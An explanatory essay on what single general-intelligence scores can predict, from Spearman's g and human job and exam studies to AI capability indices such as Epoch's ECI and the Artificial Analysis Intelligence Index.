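# What a single general-intelligence score can and cannot say about an agent's abilities in particular fields

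## What a general-intelligence score is and what may be inferred from it

A general-intelligence score is one number meant to summarise how able an agent is across many kinds of mental task. The most familiar example for people is IQ, which psychologists compute from short tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and abstract reasoning. For AI models, capability indices such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combine results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) into one figure. People use both kinds of score to guess at things nobody has measured directly, such as whether an applicant will make a good engineer or whether a new AI model can handle legal work. How accurate those guesses are depends partly on how the score is produced.

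### Spearman's correlations

The English psychologist Charles Spearman first gave the idea of general intelligence a statistical basis in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He drew partly on examination rankings, corrected for age, from a preparatory school whose boys mostly went on to Harrow. He also tested the boys' sense of pitch by sounding two notes on a monochord, a one-stringed instrument, and having each boy write down which was higher. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he had a ranking of musical ability as well. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of rankings, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

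| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every entry is positive. Boys who did well in Latin and Greek also did well in French and, more surprisingly, were better at telling two nearly identical notes apart. Twenty-two boys at one school are a very small sample, but *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* notes that researchers have since replicated the finding across cultures and populations. This pattern, in which scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, is called the positive manifold.

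Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on something common to all of them, plus something peculiar to itself. As an equation:

score on a test = (loading of that test) × g + specific part

Here g, the general factor, is the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of what the tests have in common, and a test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two tests must equal the product of their loadings. We can check this against the table using Classics, French, English and music, which can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the two pairs' correlations should give the same result for each split, because each product contains all four loadings once. The results are close: 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42, 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.44 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. Other sets of four tests fit less well. With mathematics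 and pitch in place of English and music, the products range from 0.37 to 0.46.

Results from larger test batteries depart systematically from the simple equation. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation (Kovacs and Conway, 2019). Most researchers therefore place broad specific abilities, such as verbal and visuospatial ability, between g and the individual tests. Spearman himself had seen a hint of this. Latin grammar and Latin translation shared something that French prose and French dictation did not, and he estimated it at about a quarter of what each pair had in common.

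### How to turn several scores into one

The simplest way to make a general score is to add up the test scores. A slightly more refined way is to compute the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation in the scores.

Suppose a battery has three tests, verbal, numerical and spatial, and each pair correlates at 0.5. Each test is standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it contributes one unit of variance and the battery has three units in all. Because the correlations are all equal, the first component weights the tests equally. The variance it captures (its eigenvalue) is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, or 67% of the total. Two further components share the remaining unit.

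The 67% depends partly on the number of tests. With three uncorrelated tests, the first component would still account for 33% of the variance, because each test contributes a third of the total. With ten tests, all still correlated at 0.5, the eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the share drops to 55%. Spearman's g, fitted to the same correlations, accounts for 50% however many tests there are, because it leaves out the variance specific to each test, which a sum of scores includes. So a statement that general intelligence "explains" some percentage of test performance means little without the number of tests and the method.

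A general factor is a necessary mathematical consequence of the positive manifold, as Kovacs and Conway stress, so its existence is not a separate discovery. Whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, the calculation produces a first dimension on which every test has a positive weight.

Two people can have the same total score but different strengths. Ana scores +2 on the verbal test, +1 on the numerical and 0 on the spatial, in standard deviations from the mean. Ben scores 0, +1 and +2. Both total 3. The total has a standard deviation of about 2.45 in this battery, so both are 1.22 standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 118. They get the same general score even though their ability profiles (the separate scores) are reversed. With tests that correlate at 0.5, about 5% of people have verbal and spatial scores at least two standard deviations apart, as Ana's and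 Ben's are, and nearly a third have scores at least one apart.

### A total or a trait

A decathlon total is the sum of the points an athlete earns in the throws, jumps and runs, so a high total does not cause a long javelin throw. By contrast, if someone carries ten mediocre thermometers from room to room, the readings will correlate because one real quantity, temperature, causes all of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) use the thermometer and the economic index to illustrate this difference in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*.

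Psychologists disagree about what an IQ score represents. On the traditional view, g is a real attribute of a person and causes the scores. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, instead treat it as an index like the Dow Jones, which results from economic activity but does not drive it. Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's long-time opponent, doubted that g was more than a mathematical artefact (Tredoux, 2025, *A Gaggle of Gs*).

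Whether the score estimates a trait or is an index matters when the tests change. If it estimates a trait, a new set of suitable tests estimates the same trait, more or less precisely. If it is an index, the choice of tests is part of its definition, and the best index is the one that best predicts whatever the user cares about. Kovacs and Conway report that sufficiently diverse batteries yield identical general factors, but they reject the trait, and batteries can agree this closely without one. If two batteries of ten tests each have no test in common and every correlation between tests is 0.5, their totals correlate at 10/11, or about 0.91, whatever produces the 0.5.

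A general-intelligence score can predict performance on tasks like those in the battery about equally well whether it reflects a real common cause or is only a sum of test results. The distinction matters more for unfamiliar tasks. A real common cause would be a reason to expect the score to predict performance on a task that nobody has yet tried. A sum alone gives no such reason, so its user has to measure how well it correlates with performance on the new task.

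Even if g is a real dimension, it describes differences between people. Van der Maas and colleagues warn against concluding from one general factor that the brain contains one general-intelligence module. They compare this to chess, where the amount of training may explain why some people play better than others while explaining almost nothing about how anyone plays.

IQ also describes a person's standing relative to a reference population. Test publishers set that population's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so 130 is two standard deviations above average, or roughly the top 2%. It does not mean twice the ability of someone who scores 65. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018, while the positive correlations between different tests weakened. The same answers would therefore earn a lower IQ when compared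 with the 2018 population than with the 2005 population.

### From a correlation to a prediction

Suppose that a general score correlates at 0.5 with performance in some field, and that both follow a bell curve. If both are measured in standard deviations from the mean, the best forecast of someone's performance in the field is the correlation times the general score. A person at +3, an IQ of 145, has a forecast of +1.5. The performance of people with that score varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87. Ninety-five per cent of them perform within 1.96 × 0.87 = 1.7 of the forecast, between about −0.2 and +3.2.

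That range is wide, running from slightly below average to as exceptional in the field as on the general score. Without the general score, the range would be −1.96 to +1.96, so knowing the score narrows it by only 13% but shifts it far upward. About 4% of people with an IQ of 145 exceed +3 in the field, compared with 0.13% of the general population, so they are about thirty times as likely to be outstanding.

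The same calculation for other correlations:

| Correlation with the field | Forecast for a person at +3 | 95% range | Chance that the higher scorer of two random people is also better in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9 | −1.0 to +2.8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 to +3.2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 to +3.6 | 80% |
| 0.95 | +2.85 | +2.2 to +3.5 | 90% |

Choosing which correlation to put into the formula is often the main difficulty. In a village school in Berkshire, Spearman found that ratings of children's intelligence correlated with their discrimination of pitch, light and weight at an average of only 0.38. He argued that poor measurement had lowered the figure, corrected for it, and arrived at almost exactly 1. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, and his correction raised this to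 1.00, which was right because they had aimed at the same bands. But a corrected correlation describes how the underlying qualities are related when measurement error is removed. Somebody making a forecast from a child's test score has only the flawed test, and must use the correlation that the flawed test achieves.

A correlation also depends on the group in which it is measured. Researchers at Columbia University had found almost no relation between mental tests and students' marks. Spearman mainly blamed a hurried procedure, but he also observed that university students are selected for ability and so differ less from one another, which shrinks any correlation among them. This effect is called range restriction. Kovacs and Conway also report that different tests correlate less strongly with one another among people of higher overall ability. If correlations with performance in a field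 behave the same way, the range for the person at +3 is wider than the formula gives.

### Four things people infer

People may use a general score to judge which of two agents is better on average, to predict an agent's score on a new task, to decide whether a particular agent can do a particular task, or to identify what no agent with that score can do. They often switch between these inferences without noticing, but the same correlation between general scores and task performance supports some of them much better than others.

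A general score is most reliable for comparisons on average. If the score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability in a field, the higher scorer of two random people will be better in that field two times out of three. If their scores are three standard deviations apart, the figure is 89%. When two groups of a hundred people have average scores one standard deviation apart, the higher-scoring group will almost certainly do better on average, because individual strengths and weaknesses largely cancel over many people, as they do over many tasks.

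A forecast for a really new task is less certain because nobody knows how closely performance on it correlates with general intelligence. The forecaster has to estimate the correlation from tasks that look similar. Spearman's corrected estimates of the correlation between general intelligence and various abilities ran from 0.99 for Classics through 0.70 for music to 0.44 for judging weights. Someone who used the Classics figure to forecast the judging of weights would greatly overestimate how well a general-intelligence score predicts it.

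A general-intelligence score may not show whether a particular agent can do a particular task. If a job requires a spatial score of at least +1.5, Ben can do it and Ana cannot. A direct test of spatial ability would show this, but their identical totals would not, however precisely they were measured. Spearman accepted such cases. The best musician in his preparatory school was far from the top intellectually, and he wrote of a correlation that, "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them and even estimates their exact probability". He also wanted examiners to weigh general intelligence against specific abilities, instruction, force of will, honesty and zeal for each post.

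The strongest claim is that no agent with a given score can do a certain task. A regulator who exempted every AI model below some index value from a safety test would be relying on such a claim. A correlation cannot establish it. If general and field scores correlate at 0.5, about one in 3,800 people with an exactly average general score will be more than three standard deviations above average in the field, and the formula never puts the chance at zero, however low the general score. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the task cannot be done without a certain level of something the general score reliably tracks. For people, Kovacs and Conway suggest the processes that keep attention on a goal, which in their theory act as a bottleneck on tests of every kind. If they are right, poor attention makes failure more likely whatever the test's content, but good attention does not guarantee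 success, so a very low score would be better evidence of what a person cannot do than a very high score would be of what a person can do.

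## The case from human testing that one number predicts most

Arthur Jensen, Linda Gottfredson, Malcolm Ree, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter are among the psychologists who have argued hardest for the importance of general intelligence (g). They argue that once a forecaster has a person's general score, separate scores for verbal, numerical or mechanical ability hardly improve a forecast of how that person will do in a course or a job.

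Gottfredson (1997) argues in *Why g Matters* that g is essentially the ability to deal with complexity, so a high g helps more when a task is more complex. On this account, a task's subject matter is less important than how much information a person has to process to do it. Finding a fault in an engine and interpreting a contract have little subject matter in common, but both are complex, so the same people should tend to do well at both. According to Hunter, people with higher general ability learn more about their job, which makes them better at it. He also found that general ability helps beyond its effect on knowledge.

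If this account is right, any varied enough set of tests should yield the same g, and g should predict success in fields the tests don't cover.

### Different tests, the same general factor

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, had unusually good data for checking whether different tests find the same g. Their 436 participants, aged 18 to 79, were mostly twins raised apart, along with spouses and relatives. Each spent about a week at the University of Minnesota taking psychological and medical tests, including 42 mental tests from three batteries whose designers had different ideas about what intelligence is. One battery emphasises inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, and another emphasises patterns and shapes. The third, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, mostly has people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. No task appears in the same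 form in two batteries.

The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

Actual IQ scores from two batteries would correlate less strongly than the underlying factors, because a total still includes whatever is peculiar to each test. In the earlier example of two ten-test batteries, the totals correlate at 0.91 even though the underlying factors correlate at exactly 1. The Minnesota group's IQ scores also had a standard deviation of 19.8 points instead of the usual 15, and a wider spread of ability tends to raise correlations.

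The replication, *Still just 1 g (2008)*, was a harder test. Its 500 subjects were Dutch seamen who were close in age and somewhat restricted in their range of ability, and they took five batteries with few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. The general factors still correlated at 0.95 or more, except where one of the batteries was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar matrix-reasoning tasks. Its factor's lowest correlation with another battery's was 0.77. So a battery needs varied tests to measure the same g as other batteries. Matrix reasoning alone is not enough, even though psychologists often treat it as an especially pure measure of intelligence.

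*Just one g* also shows how much g leaves out. A test of reading relationships off a family tree had the highest loading on g, 0.85, so g accounts for 72% (the square of the loading) of the differences in people's scores on it. A test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had the lowest loading, 0.31, so g accounts for 10%. The average across all 42 tests is 38%. Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they insist that the rest is not noise, because different test batteries reliably detect the same specific abilities.

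### Intelligence at 11 and examinations at 16

The best evidence that a general score predicts performance outside the tests comes from English schools. In *Intelligence and educational achievement*, Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 children who took the Cognitive Abilities Test at age 11 and the national GCSE examinations at 16. General intelligence at 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall examination performance at 16, and it contributed to success in all 25 subjects they examined.

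Few correlations in social science are as high as 0.81. But Thompson (2013) explains in *IQ and GCSE results in England r=0.81* that this figure relates a general factor from the ability tests to a general factor from the most commonly taken GCSEs. If a pupil does well in French for reasons unrelated to other subjects, their French grade rises but their score on the general factor barely changes. The correlation with any single subject is therefore lower, and it varies a great deal between subjects.

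| Subject | Share of variance explained | Implied correlation | Chance that the higher scorer of two pupils does better in the subject | 95% range for a pupil with an IQ of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58.6% | 0.77 | 78% | +0.3 to +2.8 |
| English | 48% | 0.69 | 74% | 0.0 to +2.8 |
| Art and Design | 18.1% | 0.43 | 64% | −0.9 to +2.6 |

The shares of variance come from Deary and colleagues, and the other columns follow from the formulas in the previous section. The share for art is less than a third of the share for mathematics. A child with an IQ of 130 at age 11 will almost certainly be above average in mathematics at 16, but could easily be below average in art.

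Some of this drop may have little to do with artistic talent. Nearly every pupil takes mathematics and English, but art is optional, and the pupils who choose it may differ less from one another. Examiners may also agree less about a portfolio than about an equation. Even so, the result for art counts against using the 0.81 as a general guide. Art and Design is still a school subject with a syllabus and an examination, and many of the fields people want to make predictions about are even less like an intelligence test.

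### Job performance and the disputed correction

In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter summarized 85 years of research on hiring and reported a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which was the standard figure for a long time. They concluded that general ability was the best predictor of performance and learning for people hired without experience in the job.

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the correlation of 0.51 to Hunter's analysis of studies in which the US Employment Service compared scores on its aptitude battery with supervisors' ratings of workers. The average correlation observed in jobs of medium complexity was 0.28, not 0.51.

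Hunter first corrected for the unreliability of the ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and he assumed that their ratings correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. This step is fairly uncontroversial, since an employer wants to predict how well someone works, not how one supervisor will rate them.

The second correction, for range restriction, raised the figure from 0.36 to 0.51. If a firm hires only high scorers, the correlation among its employees will be lower than among applicants, but the firm has to choose among applicants. To correct for this, a researcher needs to know how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among employees. Hunter had no data on applicants, so he pooled the employees from all the jobs and used their spread instead. This implied that the standard deviation within a job was only 0.67 of that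 among applicants.

Sackett and colleagues argue that 0.67 is far too low. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and in the others the employers never saw the scores. Since nobody was hired on the basis of this test, hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only indirectly, through another method that happened to favour people with high ability. If a firm hires the top tenth of its applicants by an interview that correlates with the test at 0.5, the standard deviation of test scores falls only to 0.89 of its value among all applicants. It would fall to 0.67 only if the hiring method correlated with the test at 0.8 or more, and the highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find for common hiring methods were around 0.5. A later set of 264 studies from the same government programme gave a ratio of 0.94.

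They found the same problem in two analyses of European studies:

| Studies | Raw correlation | Corrected for unreliable ratings | Also corrected for range restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, medium-complexity jobs | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| European Community, 93 studies | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| United Kingdom, 12 studies | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The disagreement is mostly over whether to believe the last column or the one before it. Sackett and colleagues stop at the correction for ratings, although they assume the ratings in the British studies were slightly more reliable, which lowers that figure to 0.28. They combine this with American data from jobs of every complexity and estimate 0.31 overall. On their figures, general ability is no longer the best predictor of job performance. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, come first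 at 0.42, and tests of job knowledge reach 0.40.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputes the advice to leave studies of existing employees uncorrected. There is room for disagreement because a firm that combines several hiring methods, and later dismisses people who perform badly, could narrow the range of ability more than any single method would. Gottfredson's theory also implies that an average across simple and complex jobs will understate how much g matters in complex ones.

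Still, the objection to 0.67 looks strong. When Sackett and colleagues assumed the most severe indirect restriction they considered plausible, with one applicant in twenty hired, their estimate rose only to 0.34, or to 0.36 if the ratings were also less reliable. They accept that making no correction probably gives a slight underestimate. For the older studies, a true value somewhat above 0.31 seems more likely than one near 0.51.

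More recent studies give lower figures. In *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), Sackett, Demeke and colleagues combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people. The correlation was 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after.

Supervisors' ratings may also be a poor measure of what g predicts. Hunter (1986) reviewed a dozen studies that measured performance objectively, by having workers carry out samples of the job. General ability predicted performance on these samples much better than it predicted supervisors' ratings, and slightly better than it predicted success in training. A supervisor may give credit for punctuality, helpfulness or charm, which intelligence tests aren't meant to measure. The finding strengthens the case for g as a predictor of how well people can do a task, but does less to show that g predicts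 who will be a valuable employee, since punctuality and helpfulness also make an employee valuable.

### "Not much more than g"

These correlations don't show that one number is enough, because a list of separate abilities could predict performance much better than a general score, even if the general score predicts it well. Ree and his colleagues tested this possibility with US Air Force data in two studies whose titles both included the phrase "not much more than g".

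Recruits take the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which at the time consisted of ten tests, including arithmetic, vocabulary, mechanical comprehension and electronics knowledge. The researchers turned the ten scores into ten principal components and treated the first as g and the other nine as specific abilities. Because the components are uncorrelated, anything the other nine predict cannot be due to g.

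In the 1991 study, Ree and Earles regressed the final grades of about 78,000 recruits in 82 training courses on g alone, and then on g together with the specific components. Adding the components improved predictive accuracy only slightly, so the specific abilities had little incremental validity. In 1994, Ree, Earles and Teachout did the same for job performance, using work samples from airmen in seven jobs. Again g was the best predictor, and adding the specific components raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by only about 0.02 on average.

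An increase of 0.02 in the correlation can matter for some people. Suppose g alone correlates with performance at 0.50 and the full set of components at 0.52. The squares of the correlations add up, so the specific components together must correlate with performance at √(0.52² − 0.50²), or 0.14. This barely changes the forecast for most people. But for somebody whose specific strengths fit the job unusually well, two standard deviations above average on the combination of specific components that best predicts performance, it raises the forecast by 0.29 standard deviations, as much as nearly nine extra IQ points would.

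The studies are strong evidence that reducing the ten scores to one loses little predictive power, at least for these jobs. They are weaker evidence that specific abilities don't matter. A regression can show an ability's effect only if some test measures that ability, and this battery had no test of spatial visualisation. The design also counts whatever the tests share as g. If arithmetic scores predict grades in an electronics course, most of that predictive power is attributed to g, because arithmetic scores correlate with all the others. Defenders of g think this is correct, because an arithmetic score is mostly a measure of g and only the remainder deserves to be called a specific ability.

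Many psychologists still accept that a single general score captures most of what ability tests can predict. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* summarises research on jobs and training as showing that specific abilities often add little or nothing to the prediction, although it notes recent calls to re-examine this. For instance, Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) use a meta-analysis in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* to argue that narrow abilities have been undervalued.

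### Averages and individuals

Jensen reported that people's ratings of an occupation's level correlate at 0.90 to 0.95 with the average general score of its workers. In the US Employment Service's data, an individual's score correlates at 0.65 with the level of their occupation. The first figure is higher because averaging cancels out the effects of luck, interests and specific talents that lead one person to an unexpected job.

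For the same reason, forecasts of how large groups of applicants will compare at work are reliable even at the lower estimate of 0.31. Hiring only a few people is riskier. If a firm hired one applicant who scored two standard deviations above the average on a general test and one with an average score, the average scorer would turn out to be the better worker about a third of the time. About a quarter of such high scorers would perform below the average for all applicants. At a correlation of 0.51, only about an eighth would, so the dispute about range restriction matters to anyone hiring a single person.

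Forecasts of group averages from g are reliable only if the groups do not differ in something else that affects the outcome. In the study by Deary and colleagues, girls had no advantage in g but did better than boys in nearly every examination subject. A forecast from g alone would have predicted the same average results for both groups, and averaging over tens of thousands of pupils would not have corrected the error.

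Predicting how one person will do in one field requires the correlation for that field. The correlations here range from 0.77 for school mathematics to 0.22 for job performance in recent studies. Even the highest describes people across the whole range of ability and is little help in predicting who among the very able will be the best. If all we know about a 16-year-old is an IQ of 130 at age 11, we can predict the mathematics grade fairly confidently, but we should see some of the student's drawings before predicting the art grade.

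## How AI capability indices are built and how well they predict

Researchers who compare AI models usually can't give them all the same tests, as psychologists can with the people in a study. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, sometimes within months, and few people run old models on new benchmarks. A plain average of each model's scores would therefore favor models tested on easier benchmarks.

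Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), at the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoid this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by estimating the difficulty of benchmarks and the capability of AI models together. Epoch AI uses their method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper's results are strong evidence that one number can predict how an AI model will do in many fields.

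### One capability for every benchmark

Ho and colleagues assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark follows this equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. The slope sets how fast scores rise with capability. It is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because an AI model that can answer one can answer most of them, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

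An AI model has the same C on every benchmark, whether the subject is algebra, software or geography, so the equation cannot represent a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at code.

The paper puts the capability of GPT-5 at 2.65 and that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at 1.77. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. For GPT-5, 3 × (2.65 − 2) = 1.95, and σ(1.95) is 88%. For GPT-4o, 3 × (1.77 − 2) = −0.69, which gives 33%. Other benchmarks would separate the same two AI models very differently:

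| Difficulty | Slope | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 88% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 66% | 44% |
| 3.5 | 3 | 7% | 0.6% |

We can compare AI models that have no benchmark in common by reading the curve backwards, from score to capability. Suppose an old model, A, scores 33% and a stronger one, B, scores 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 3. B is then 0.88 ahead of A in capability, similar to the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. If B scores 33% and a new model, C, scores 88% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, C is 0.88 ahead of B and therefore 1.76 ahead of A.

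Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the models' capabilities, using least squares. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust these values to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

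The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, because only the difference C − D matters. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling all the slopes doesn't change them either. The researchers set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an ECI score of 150 is not comparable to an IQ of 150.

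### How accurate the predictions are

The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in results that the predictions account for. Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate predictive accuracy, because the capability estimates were based partly on the same scores.

For a fairer test, they split the data into ten parts and predicted each part from a fit to the other nine. R² was 0.86, and predictions were typically off by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 points (implied by their fit statistics) for scores included in the fit. The 0.86 is higher than the averages for single benchmarks mainly because it pools all the benchmarks, and differences in benchmark difficulty alone explain much of the variation in pooled scores.

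An error of 10 points hardly matters when two AI models are as far apart as GPT-5 and GPT-4o. But GPT-5 is only 0.14 ahead of o3. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty midway between the two models, the equation predicts a lead of about 10 points for GPT-5. If each model's score typically misses its prediction by 10 points, independently of the other's, o3 will score higher nearly a quarter of the time.

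The equation also can't forecast a score on a benchmark that no AI model has taken. It requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which researchers can estimate only after several models have taken it.

There is better evidence on tasks outside the index. METR, a research organisation, measures an AI model's time horizon: the length of task, in the time people need for it, that the AI model completes half the time. METR's time horizons are not among the 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues took about 60% of the AI models that METR had measured, fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict the other 40%. R² was 0.85. The fitted relationship is:

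time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives about three hours for GPT-5 and seven minutes for GPT-4o.

They then tried to predict time horizons from one benchmark at a time. Eighteen benchmarks had enough AI models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real software problems, and METR's tasks are also about software, yet the benchmark's R² was negative, so guessing the average time horizon every time would have been more accurate. Six benchmarks beat the combined score, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at 0.97, but none of the six shared more than 13 models with METR's data.

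| What is being predicted | Predictor | R² | Out of sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within a benchmark (more than 25 scores) | Capability | 0.71 | No |
| Scores within a benchmark (more than 40 scores) | Capability | 0.81 | No |
| Scores on all benchmarks, pooled | Capability | 0.86 | Yes |
| METR time horizons | Capability | 0.85 | Yes |
| METR time horizons | One benchmark (median of 18) | 0.62 | Yes |

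The result for time horizons is impressive but rests on few cases. The combined score was available for about 26 AI models, so its predictions were tested on only about ten. Release date alone would probably predict much of the variation too, since newer models tend to have both higher capabilities and longer time horizons.

### What the predictions miss

A residual is the difference between an actual score and the score that the single number predicts. Ho and colleagues found patterns in the residuals, not just noise. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether AI models can work out where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code, and Google DeepMind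 more for tasks involving images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second dimension, on which Claude models tend to stand out.

They assume for simplicity that a single number can cleanly capture an AI model's capabilities, though they write that this "is of course not the case". They wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative at all.

Epoch now publishes separate indices for some fields, and these can reverse the general ranking. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

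### Correlations between fields, and the effect of time

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a pattern that closely parallels Spearman's positive manifold in human test scores. Epoch AI ranked AI models on each of 15 benchmarks and calculated the correlation between every pair of rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

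The drop in correlation from 0.79 to 0.68 is small. If scores follow bell curves, the better of two AI models on one benchmark has about an 80% chance of being better on another benchmark in the same category, and about a 75% chance on one from a different category. So a mathematics score predicts coding performance nearly as well as it predicts performance on other mathematics benchmarks. This is good evidence for a single index, and Epoch cites it as a reason to have one.

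Epoch also warns that the correlations depend heavily on which AI models are in the sample. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark will rank those two the same way, so two benchmarks that both cover a long period will correlate strongly even if they disagree about models released at the same time.

Pooling AI models from different years can substantially raise the correlation between two abilities. Suppose that mathematics and coding scores correlate at only 0.3 among models released in the same month, and that each score has a variance of 1 within a month. Suppose also that both abilities improve together over several years, and that this shared improvement has a standard deviation of 2, twice that of the scores within a month. Pooling the models from all those years adds 4 to the variance of each score and 4 to their covariance,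 so the correlation rises to (0.3 + 4)/(1 + 4), or 0.86.

Pooling AI models with different release dates tends to raise the correlations between their scores, which is the reverse of range restriction. Spearman corrected his schoolboys' rankings for age, since older boys would do better at everything, but Epoch did not correct its correlations for release date. Its correlations are a fair guide to whether next year's AI models will be better than this year's in most fields. Someone choosing between models released this month needs the correlation among those models, which is probably lower.

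### An index with weights chosen by hand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a much simpler method for its Intelligence Index. It runs a fixed set of tests and combines the results using weights it chooses. Version 5, which the company released in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability 25% each. The coding share is split between Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) and FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), which grades a model's changes to a program by whether the program's maintainer would accept them. Accuracy on factual questions counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding made-up answers counts for 5%.

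Weights like these can decide which AI model ranks first. Suppose one model scores 70 on coding and 50 on everything else, while another scores 60 and 54. If coding counts for 25% of the total, the second model leads by 55.5 to 55. Raising coding's weight to 40% puts the first model ahead by 58 to 56.4.

The ECI has no weights of this kind. Its fit gives more influence to benchmarks that separate AI models well, and almost none to a benchmark on which every model scores 99%. People still choose which benchmarks to include, and Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Their main results are fairly robust to changes in the set of benchmarks. When they dropped random sets of benchmarks a hundred times, the median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 from the full set.

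They also looked for signs that AI developers had inflated the index by training for particular benchmarks. Capabilities came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publicise than on other benchmarks, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis's approach lets anyone see what a score consists of and recalculate it with other weights. Every AI model also takes the same tests. But a 58 on version 5 is not comparable with a 58 on version 4, because the tests have changed. The company launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to follow capability over time.

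Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on both indices in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it an ECI of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. It scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 still led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting, but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. A single model can therefore have more than one general score, depending on how much computing its user pays for.

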